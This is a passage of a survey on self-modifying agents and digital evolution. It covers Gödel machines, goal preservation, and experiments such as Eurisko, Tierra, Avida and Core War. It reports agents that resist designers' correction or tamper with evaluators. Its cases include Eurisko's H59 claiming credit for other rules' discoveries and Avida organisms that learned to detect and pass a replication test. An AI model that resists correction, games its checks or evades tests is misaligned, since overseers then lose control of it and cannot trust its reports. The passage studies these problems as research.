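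Even when a proof exists, the machine may take too long to find it. Its initial searcher runs programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets 1/10^20 of the time. Schmidhuber's theorem that this search is optimal ignores constant factors, including this one. The machine may later speed up its searcher, but only after finding a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

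A further difficulty arises when the new program will itself act on proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine about to modify itself would have reason to check that whatever it proves afterwards will be true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't in general establish this about its own proofs. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent of this type can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. Each generation could then prove less than the last, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

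Some approaches partly avoid this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite, and describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which an endless sequence of agents never falls below a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. None of these approaches supplies the missing axioms about the world.

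A Gödel machine that finds no proofs keeps running its original program, so its goal never changes, but it never improves either. Later work has mostly tried to get more improvement by requiring less certainty. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts a change when statistical evidence shows an improvement on a specified objective, and that limits the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The system spreads a fixed allowance for error over all its tests. If the total allowance is 5 percent, the first test might use 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and so on. The tenth would then get only about 0.005 percent, so later changes need much stronger evidence and the system will miss more real improvements.

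*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that better measures of improvement cannot remove the difficulty, because it comes from self-reference. A program can contain a description of itself and of the procedure that checks it, so it can be written to do the opposite of what the checker predicts. The paper avoids this by restricting the checker to a finite set of proposals and a bounded evaluation. For example, a test that runs for an hour on 500 tasks always produces a result, but the result applies only to those tasks.

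These alternatives to proof still judge each change by a criterion that the system does not choose. The same is true of *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026). Its agent rewrites the prompts, tools and code around a frozen language model, but every version is scored on the same distribution of user tasks.

### Three ways of valuing the future

A more direct approach is to give an agent full freedom to change its goal and calculate whether it would. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, in each round, both an ordinary action and the utility function it will have from the next round on. It can choose any utility function. The model deliberately gives the agent more freedom than real agents have, because an agent that declines to change its goal when it has every option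 will also decline when it has fewer.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each round. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future round by the goal it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal and assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
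- A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and takes into account that a changed self will make different choices.

Suppose the agent expects to earn 0.6 per round if it keeps playing as it does now, and that a successor satisfied with any position would earn only 0.1. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a constant 1 per round adds up to 10.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
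|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because every position will then seem perfect. The ignorant agent is indifferent and might change its goal by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.6 this round and 0.1 in every later one, which comes to 1.5, so it keeps its goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds generally for realistic agents that choose optimally. An optimal agent rejects a change that would make it act worse, by its original goal, in any situation that has some chance of arising, because the change lowers the expected value. It may make only changes that leave its actual behaviour equally good by that goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain from it. The later theorem also covers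 agents that break ties arbitrarily.

Everitt and colleagues think that agents built to maximize utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, have the kind of incentive found in the hedonistic case. Once such an agent has set its utility to 1, its only remaining goal may be to survive and keep anyone from changing it back. They call this a survival agent and compare it to a computer virus, which is very simple but can still be hard to stop. It would be the agent in this theory closest to the software that Farmer and Belin feared, but it would arise from a planning error rather than from selection.

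The theorem covers changes to an agent's goal but not to the information that the goal depends on, so a fixed goal may not be enough to keep the agent under control. A realistic chess agent would not set its utility to 1, but it might alter the chess program to report a win after every move. This evaluation exploit would leave the agent's goal intact.

The other limit is that a realistic agent protects its goal from everyone, including its designers. Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist if its designers specified the goal wrongly and try to correct it. The foresight that prevents drift therefore also makes the agent harder to control.

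*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims that designers can avoid this. They first ensure that an agent can block an update only by openly refusing it. They then give the agent a new goal, which is to act as it would under the original goal but accept updates. The paper argues that this works for any reward function without reducing performance, unless the original goal values the agent's own survival for its own sake. It also describes a version that the agent passes on to any agents it creates, which an evolving population would need.

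### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume the agent always picks the best action and knows its environment perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop these assumptions one at a time and find that the results depend heavily on the type of imperfection.

Consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available by a small amount ε. If future rounds count γ times as much as the round before, the value it may have lost by round t, as measured from that round, can be as large as

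ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the maximum is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 in the first round, about 0.1 by round 23, about 1 by round 45, and everything by round 67.

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. In the first round, a loss of the full 10 points in round 67 is valued at less than 0.01, which is within the error that the agent tolerates. The agent may therefore accept a self-modification that ruins it later. An agent that cannot modify itself may make an equally large mistake in each round, but the mistake does not make its later choices worse.

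Errors in the agent's knowledge do not compound in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. With a comparable error in its beliefs about the environment, the loss is at most about 1.65. The agent keeps acting on a nearly correct utility function or set of beliefs, and has no reason to change itself in ways that it would judge to be worse.

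Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline like this. Their agents can modify themselves without restriction, and nobody can correct them. But real agents make mistakes in their choices, so the theorem about realistic agents gives little assurance about them over long periods. Even for a nearly rational agent, a smaller ε only delays the worst-case loss. With ε = 0.001 instead of 0.01, the agent could still lose everything by round 89.

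### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show that self-modification can make it impossible to guarantee that an agent will learn from later data, even if its utility function never changes. Their agent makes any change it can prove will raise its utility immediately, given the data it has. It may change its learning rule, the range of hypotheses it can represent, its architecture, the machine it runs on, or the procedure by which it approves changes. They call the conflict between immediate utility and later learning the utility–learning tension.

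Suppose an agent labels points on a line as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit. A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points. With 20 training examples, the agent can therefore match every label at degree 19, even if coin tosses decided the labels and no rule could predict the next one.

The general result uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent is still guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever the data, exactly when the VC dimension of everything it could reach stays below some finite limit.

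To stay within the limit, they propose that every change meet two conditions. The agent must do better on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family of rules whose capacity is fixed in advance. With high probability, every change that meets these fixed criteria reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount, so the agent can make only a limited number of changes before improvement stops. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best rule in the family achieves 10 percent, and each change must remove at least 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

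The gates work only if the agent cannot rewrite them. Wang and colleagues write that an agent may face pressure to weaken the constraint, so the gate needs protection, and any protection the agent can modify needs protection too. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the capacity limit, but they do not claim to have solved this regress.

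This agent is short-sighted, so the result does not contradict Everitt and colleagues. An agent that foresaw losing its ability to learn, and cared about later performance, would have a reason to reject the change. The practical importance of the result is uncertain. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, large neural networks often do well on new data even though worst-case theory provides no useful guarantee that they will. An agent that loses such a guarantee could therefore still learn well. Wang and colleagues' proof that an agent will keep expanding also assumes a utility function that directly rewards capacity.

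*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the idea to human control. Developers correct AI systems largely through training, including training on human ratings, so they can no longer steer a system whose changes to itself have left it unable to learn from a limited amount of correction. This argument is based on the theorem rather than on observation of such a system, but it describes how people could lose control of an agent that neither changes its goal nor resists anyone.

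### Selection does not look ahead

A realistic agent uses its present goal to judge what a changed version of itself would do. Selection has no such step, so variants that leave more copies become common, however they would have scored on the earlier criterion. Selection can favour lineages that later produce good designers, as in Harris's model, but only after the other lineages have fallen behind.

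Suppose that in each generation, every program is replaced by as many copies of itself as the score it reports. Of 1,000 programs, 999 do their work and accurately report a score of 1. A mutation makes the remaining one report 10 while doing no work. The number of working programs stays at 999, while the mutant's line grows from 1 to 10, then 100, then 1,000.

| Generation | Exaggerators' share | Average reported score | Average real work |
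|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 5.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 9.18 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 9.91 | 0.01 |

After three generations, the exaggerators make up about half the population. Reported scores have improved more than fivefold, although the average program does half as much work. In the Price equation, selection acts on whatever varies with the number of offspring, which here is the reported score.

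Starting from a rarer mutant makes little difference, since one exaggerator in a million would need six generations instead of three. Smaller exaggerations spread more slowly. Programs that overstated their scores by 10 percent would need about 72 generations to grow from one in 1,000 to half the population. As in Harris's deception example, an upper limit on scores would not prevent this, because programs that reported the maximum would still take over.

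The result resembles the hedonistic agent's choice because in both cases the change is judged by the new criterion. But a population cannot avoid the mistake by planning differently, as the hedonistic agent could. Even if all 999 honest programs were realistic agents that refused to alter their goals, their refusal would not slow the one that exaggerates. A realistic agent might also have a reason to exaggerate without changing its goal, if more copies of itself would help achieve that goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is about whether a single agent keeps its goal, so it does not limit which agents become common.

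In this example, an outside evaluator that measured the work and allotted copies accordingly would solve the problem, because the exaggerator would score zero and leave no descendants. This works only if the programs cannot tamper with the evaluator, which was hard to ensure in an early AI program that could edit its own rules.

### Eurisko

Eurisko was a discovery program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed over the following years. It used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalize it". Because Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, it could apply them to one another to create new ones. Each concept had a Worth score of up to 1,000, which rose or fell with experience. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, a journalistic account, describes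 the program as testing concepts "by natural selection".

Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues at first could not see what made it so good, but then found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture. This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard placed in it. The eventual solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, much like the unchangeable gate that Wang and colleagues suggest.

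The evidence for this famous case is thin. Lenat describes it in a single paragraph, without the rule's code or a record of the run. It also matches the self-scoring example only in part. H59 credited itself with other rules' discoveries, and the existing scoring rule raised its score as a result. It did not rewrite that rule or enter its own score. A high Worth gave a heuristic priority over others but did not make it multiply. Lenat also intervened in Eurisko's evolution. While it worked on a war game, he reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He attributed 60 percent of the program's success in that game to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko.

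The game involved designing fleets of spaceships, and Eurisko's fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Simulated battles under the published rules decided which designs were better, so no heuristic could improve a fleet's record by assigning itself credit. Eurisko found loopholes in the rules instead. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so the program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 aboard, so the ship could fight as well as before.

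## Experiments with self-copying programs that have no set goal

Lenat could delete the heuristics he disliked and reward the ones he liked. In other experiments, researchers write the rules of a simulated computer, put self-copying programs into it, and let them compete without ranking them. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to directly testing the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody chooses what survives, although the programs are tiny and run in environments built for them.

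### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes a simulated computer called Tierra, with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions, which could copy itself and do nothing else. The program finds the addresses of its beginning and end, subtracts one from the other to get its length, reserves a free block of that length, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then receives its own simulated processor and does the same.

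The processors take turns to run. Once programs occupy about 80 percent of memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them. It mostly deletes the oldest first, but it deletes programs that cause many errors sooner. Tierra also introduces mistakes. It flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, flips others at random throughout memory, and occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrongly. A program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run the code of any other.

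One flipped bit can produce a parasite in Tierra. Short patterns mark places in a program's code: 1111 for the beginning, 1110 for the end, and 1100 for the copying routine about halfway along. If a mutation changes 1100 to 1110, the program treats the start of its copying routine as its end. It measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those, so its offspring have no copying routine. When one of these offspring looks for the routine, Tierra searches the surrounding memory and may find a neighbour's, which the offspring runs to copy itself. This does not directly harm the neighbour, but the parasite is shorter, copies itself faster, and competes for the same space.

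Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. Other types followed:

| Length | Type | How it copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Runs its own copying routine |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resistant host | Runs its own routine; the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| 51 | Second parasite | Survives among resistant hosts |
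| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Takes over the processors of parasites that run its code |
| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Succeeds only next to similar programs |
| 27 | Cheater | Sits between social programs and captures control as it passes |

Ray tested some of these relationships separately. When he put one 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts, it multiplied a little and then disappeared. With the ancestor as host, the host and parasite populations rose and fell in a stable cycle. One 51-instruction parasite could live with the resistant hosts, but fourteen other variants of that length could not. Ray did not work out how that parasite got around the resistance, but he traced how the hyper-parasite works. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returns to the parasite. The routine replaces the location and length stored in the parasite's processor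 with those of the hyper-parasite, and from then on that processor copies the hyper-parasite.

Parasitism, defence and counter-defence can evolve without anyone designing them, since the ancestor contained none of them. It is less clear how readily they evolve in other systems, because Tierra's rules let every program run every other program's code, so changing a single bit of the ancestor could produce a parasite.

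Ray concluded that the programs "invent their own fitness functions". He meant that an advantage depends on which other programs are present. Resistance to parasites is valuable while they are common and useless once they have gone. Parasites can also preserve variety. In a run without mutations, Ray started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only the eight shortest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite to the same mix, 15 host lengths remained after 35 million instructions.

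Nobody scored the programs, but Ray could steer their evolution through how he divided processor time. If every program gets equal turns, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer turns to copy themselves. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. If turns are proportional to program length, this advantage disappears. In long runs under that rule, programs stayed near 80 instructions until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed, then were replaced by programs of 400 to 800 instructions within another one or two million. Controlling a shared resource can therefore push evolution in a broad direction, but Ray could not have predicted the cheaters from the rule for dividing time.

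### Avida and the test that failed

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown began developing Avida in 1993. They modelled it on Tierra but gave each program private memory. By default, no program can run another's code, so Tierra's kind of parasite cannot arise. Avida also adds rewards. In the environment that *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes, programs that compute any of nine logical functions, such as "and" or "equals", can execute more instructions per unit of time and so copy themselves faster.

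This setup combines the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Researchers decide which computations to reward but do not choose parents or make copies. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes the result as a mixture of an intrinsic criterion (self-reproduction) and an external one that the researcher provides.

The external part strongly affects what evolves. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* compares worlds that reward zero, ten, or 78 computations. With ten rewarded, different populations acquired different combinations of them. With no rewards, the programs evolved only genes for replication, so competition to copy faster was not enough to produce any other skill in a world as bare as Avida's.

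*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Ofria once tried to stop Avida's programs from copying faster. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to separate their robustness to mutation from the benefit of performing rewarded tasks. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. This should have kept replication rates from ever rising, and at first they did not rise, but later they began to climb.

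Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so the organisms could no longer use them to detect the test. Replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks that raised their speed only some of the time.

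Some arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose a task doubles copying speed and a mutant performs it half the time. Half of such mutants perform it during the test, and the system deletes them. The rest pass and then copy themselves about 1.5 times as fast as their parents on average. If the parents' line doubles every generation, the surviving mutants make up for the deleted half after two generations and then pull ahead, at least until another mutation triggers another test.

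Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. He was now measuring the behaviour he wanted to prevent where it happened, instead of relying on a sample taken under special conditions.

The evidence is a first-hand anecdote without data on how many runs went this way, and Lehman and colleagues chose it from 90 submissions because it was surprising. It therefore cannot establish how often selection defeats a filter, only that this can happen even when the experimenter writes the rules, owns the machine and can delete anything in it, and when the organisms have no foresight or concept of a test. In Harris's model, programs gain by deceiving whoever allocates computing. The programs in this experiment had nobody to persuade, but selection favored those that responded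 to a difference between the measurement and normal conditions.

### Programs that began to copy themselves

Ray and the developers of Avida wrote their first self-copying programs by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a program would arise from random code.

Their main experiments use a language called BFF, an extension of a deliberately minimal language with only a few one-character commands. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, ten are instructions, including two that copy a byte from one place to another. A run proceeds as follows:

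1. Fill 131,072 programs with 64 random bytes each.
2. Pick pairs of programs at random and join each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
3. Run the string as a single program for a limited number of steps. It can overwrite any part of itself.
4. Cut it in half, return both halves to the population, and repeat.

Nothing in this procedure creates or removes a program. A program multiplies only if, when run, it writes its own contents over its partner's.

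In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds. Random mutation sped this up but was not necessary, since takeovers occurred in about half the runs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings. To check whether the replicators had been present from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 populations for only 128 rounds, and three had a takeover. When they planted a working replicator in each population, 22 percent had a takeover in the same time, so most replicators die out even when they are there from the beginning.

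How often self-copying programs arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly all runs. Self-copying also arose with the instruction sets of two real microprocessors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. It never arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, only one random string in about 10^60 would work. When the researchers planted replicators in either version, they often took over quickly, so these languages can sustain self-copying programs, but random code is very unlikely to contain one.

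Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify one another. A later study by some of the same researchers disputes this. The original experiments could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, use a direct test, which runs a program repeatedly against random neighbours and counts how many of its 64 bytes reliably persist. A program with at least 48 passes. They then compared BFF with simply generating programs at random:

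| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in BFF | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. The researchers knew which bytes would be useful, so the last two rows do not fairly represent blind chance. Interaction does beat uniform sampling by a factor of about six, but it is not an especially powerful way to search, since just including more instructions does better. Interaction is essential only for the next step, because a replicator cannot spread if programs never interact. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how copied fragments could combine into longer ones, replicators still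 appeared but did not take over.

The first self-copying program arises fairly easily in BFF, partly because the simulated machine supplies the copy instruction, provides each program with a neighbour to overwrite, and runs whatever results. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts program-based systems with cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple local rules, in which the replicator's own structure has to contain the machinery that builds the copy. Ordinary software that copied itself between computers would need far more code than a BFF replicator, and the SUBLEQ result suggests that the odds of a self-copying program arising spontaneously fall quickly as the required length grows.

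*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) adds tasks to this kind of experiment. Its programs also start out random, and the system never copies them, but programs that correctly compute a polynomial interact more often. Over a million rounds, self-copying and the ability to solve the tasks evolved together. Self-copying programs eventually overwrote any that could solve their task but not copy themselves. As in Avida, the researchers chose the tasks.

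### How to tell whether evolution has stalled

Ray hoped that Tierra would produce something like the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals more than 500 million years ago. Ray (1997) acknowledged that experiments in digital evolution had changed replicators dramatically but had not produced complex, hierarchical structures like those of living things. Most artificial evolutionary systems still plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

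Researchers disagree about what to measure when judging whether a system has reached a plateau. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes two camps. One considers a system open-ended if it keeps producing new things. The other also requires that the system's complexity can grow without a limit set in advance. A population whose programs each gained one useless instruction per generation would meet the first camp's definition forever. The second camp's definition excludes this population only if useless instructions do not count toward complexity.

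An early and influential measure, by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, tracks evolutionary activity. Each component of the population, such as a particular genotype, has a counter that rises while the component persists. Useless novelties usually vanish before their counters get high. A comparison population, in which survival is random, shows how much persistence to expect from luck. An open-ended system should keep producing new components that outlast this baseline. When Bedau and others applied such statistics in 1997 to Evita, a simpler relative of Tierra, they did not find the pattern they saw in the fossil record. Evita had no parasites, so the result is only limited evidence about Tierra, but Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's programs and found no growth.

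Other measures use compression. To detect takeovers, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated the information per byte from how often each byte value occurs, then subtracted the compressed size per byte. Random bytes carry 8 bits each and do not compress, so they score about zero. A population of copies of one program with 64 different bytes carries 6 bits per byte and compresses to almost nothing, so it scores nearly 6. The measure is good at detecting when self-copying has begun. But a population of identical copies scores close to the maximum for programs of that length, so a high score is not evidence that evolution is continuing.

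A newer approach uses an AI model to judge novelty. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) feeds images of a simulation to a model trained on pictures and text, and scores each image by how little it resembles earlier ones. This captures any kind of visible novelty, but only if the model can distinguish it. *TerraLingua* (2026) argues that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, while an open-ended system might produce novelty along dimensions that nobody anticipated. A plateau on one measure could therefore hide change on another, although systems such as Tierra have existed for decades and nobody has identified a major change that the measures missed.

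### Why novelty runs out

Part of the explanation is that programs in simple worlds have few ways to improve. If only copying matters and every program gets equal turns to run, a program gains by becoming shorter, and a replicator of 22 instructions can't get much shorter. In the Forth experiments of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, some very short replicators hardly changed after they appeared, and longer ones stayed broadly similar. Avida gives programs more ways to improve by rewarding other tasks, but the list of rewarded tasks is finite.

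Copying errors also limit how long a program can become. At one error per 1,000 instructions, an 80-instruction program has a 92 percent chance of an error-free copy. At 800 instructions the chance is 45 percent, and at 1,400 it is 25 percent. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after the dominant programs grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the error rate stayed the same. Ray thought their genomes may simply have "melted". In one run with selection for large size, programs grew past 23,000 instructions, but they did not develop organs or anything like them.

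Another possibility is that digital organisms do not combine. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) observes that programs like those in Tierra mutate and compete but generally do not form lasting partnerships that become new kinds of individual, as the ancestors of complex cells did. Biologists consider such mergers important steps in the history of life.

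Researchers have not established which of these limits matters most, but a few experiments have tested remedies. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) examines niche construction, in which organisms alter their surroundings and thereby change what selection favours. Passive niche construction was not enough to make complexity grow in a million-generation run compared with a sham control. This result counts against the hope that organisms and their environment will make each other more complex given enough time.

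The computer scientist Lee Spector coined the term "autoconstructive evolution" for systems in which programs build their own descendants. Tierra and Avida are simple cases, because their programs copy themselves exactly except for random errors, which supply the variation. In Spector's language Push, a program can leave any code on a designated stack when it finishes, and that code becomes its child. The program therefore determines how its children differ from it, and in some experiments the methods of variation changed substantially as the population evolved. When people use Push to solve problems, however, a test still determines which programs become parents, so the programs control variation but not selection, much as in Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors.

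### Recent claims of continuing novelty

Several recent systems appear to do better, generally because they have an additional source of novelty. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) reports sustained diversity, including self-replicating patterns, among small neural networks that compete for space on a grid. The search rewards novelty, measured partly with an image-recognition model. According to the paper, using this model may bias the system towards differences that matter in natural photographs. Rewarding novelty also gives the system a set goal, which is to produce patterns that look different.

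In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life*, a language model proposes a new target after each stage, and the simulation then evolves towards it. This produces more novelty from one stage to the next, but the ideas come from the language model. *TerraLingua* objects to prompting models to explore, because the prompt gives them an agenda, and instead lets language-model agents live together without a specified objective. The agents develop behaviour that nobody asked for, but they start with what their models learned from human writing, so it is hard to tell how much of the novelty evolved and how much came from that training.

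Another approach is to make the space of possibilities unlimited. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) continues work by Hiroki Sayama, who assigned fitness to patterns of any size using a hash function, a formula that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number. In Sayama's original simulations, new patterns kept appearing without an apparent limit, because there were always larger ones to try, and the patterns gradually grew. This is a counterexample to the idea that a fixed criterion must end novelty. But a hash value is unrelated to what a pattern can do, so patterns with high scores are no more capable than those with low scores.

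These claims are therefore modest. Together they make it plausible that a system can keep generating variety, by some measure and for as long as anyone has run it. None of them involves organisms that steadily gained general ability while competing only to survive, which evolution alone would need to produce for the argument about losing control to hold.

### Mutation by language model

Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer for several reasons, the most urgent being safety. A program that evolved on real machines might become a virus or worm that nobody could eradicate. On a simulated computer, the organisms are only data. He added that this precaution might be unnecessary, because real machine languages are so brittle that nearly any mutation breaks a program. He cited Farmer and Belin's suggestion that making self-copying programs less brittle was probably the central problem for the field.

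Brittleness now offers less protection. The experiments with Z80 and 8080 instructions show that at least some real instruction sets allow self-copying programs to arise and spread, if a simulator runs them under favourable rules. Mutations also no longer need to be random. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors try to crash one another in a shared memory. The model received a short manual and a warrior's code, then proposed a change that might improve the warrior.

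In each round, the system evolves a new warrior against all the previous winners. Unlike Tierra, it has an explicit fitness function. At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors divide a fixed number of points. In a battle between two, the total is always 2, so if one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. The rule never changes and the score has an upper limit, but what it takes to score well changes with the opponents. The average score in a two-warrior battle is always 1, however good the warriors become, so the scores cannot show progress. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured progress against 317 human-written warriors.

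Warriors that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7 percent of human warriors on average. After 1,000 steps of evolution against a single human opponent, the average warrior beat or tied with about 28 percent. Warriors evolved over many rounds became more general, and one of the best beat or tied with about 85 percent. Warriors that ran many processes in parallel tended to do best, since an opponent has to stop every process to win. As in Tierra, competition for survival favoured programs that were hard to stop, although nobody had specified how they should survive.

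This arms race slowed down too, with behaviour changing less from round to round. Separate runs converged on similar behaviour, though not similar code. Some of the slowing came from the setup, because each new winner makes up a smaller share of the opponents that the next must face. Runs in which each warrior faced all earlier winners had 77 percent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, than runs in which each faced only the latest winner.

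Language models thus remove one obstacle to the evolution of software, the rarity of useful mutations. However, the warriors can only fight in Core War, and their code cannot run outside the simulator. They also have no access to the model that edits them. If someone moved a warrior to another computer and ran the simulator there, it could copy itself around the simulated memory, but it would stop receiving intelligent mutations unless someone also supplied a language model.

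## Experiments on what a fixed objective prevents and permits

Core War's scoring rule stayed the same, but programs always had new opponents to beat. Engineers more often use evolution to reach a goal chosen in advance, with a fitness function that measures how close each candidate comes to it. In experiments with simulated robots and small programs, such a function has sometimes led the search away from the goal. In other experiments, candidates have scored well without doing what the engineer wanted.

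### Scores that point the wrong way

A fitness function is deceptive if following it leads the search away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares the problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and loosens only when they push both fingers further in. Someone who judged each move by how far apart it brought the fingers would never get free.

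Their main experiment uses a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that show the direction of the goal. The robot has a fixed time to reach the goal, and its fitness is a constant minus its final distance from the goal. Suppose the constant is 300. A robot that gets stuck in a dead end 20 units from the goal scores 280. Another that takes the only route to the goal might run out of time 80 units away and score 220. Selection then favours the robot in the dead end over the one on the correct route.

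Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new:

1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which in this case is the point where it stops.
2. Compare that behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones.
3. Add it to the archive if it is different enough from what is already there.
4. Let the robots with the most unusual behaviour reproduce, with mutations, and repeat.

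The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k behaviours most similar to it, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance between two stopping points. If k is 3 and the nearest earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away, a robot's novelty is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. If they stopped 10, 12 and 14 units away, it is about 147. The first robot to reach a dead end therefore scores well, but the hundredth does not. Robots that try another corridor then score higher, even if they finish further from the goal. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can end the search.

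Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with selection for closeness to the goal and with random selection, using the same mutation method in each. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Selection for closeness | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
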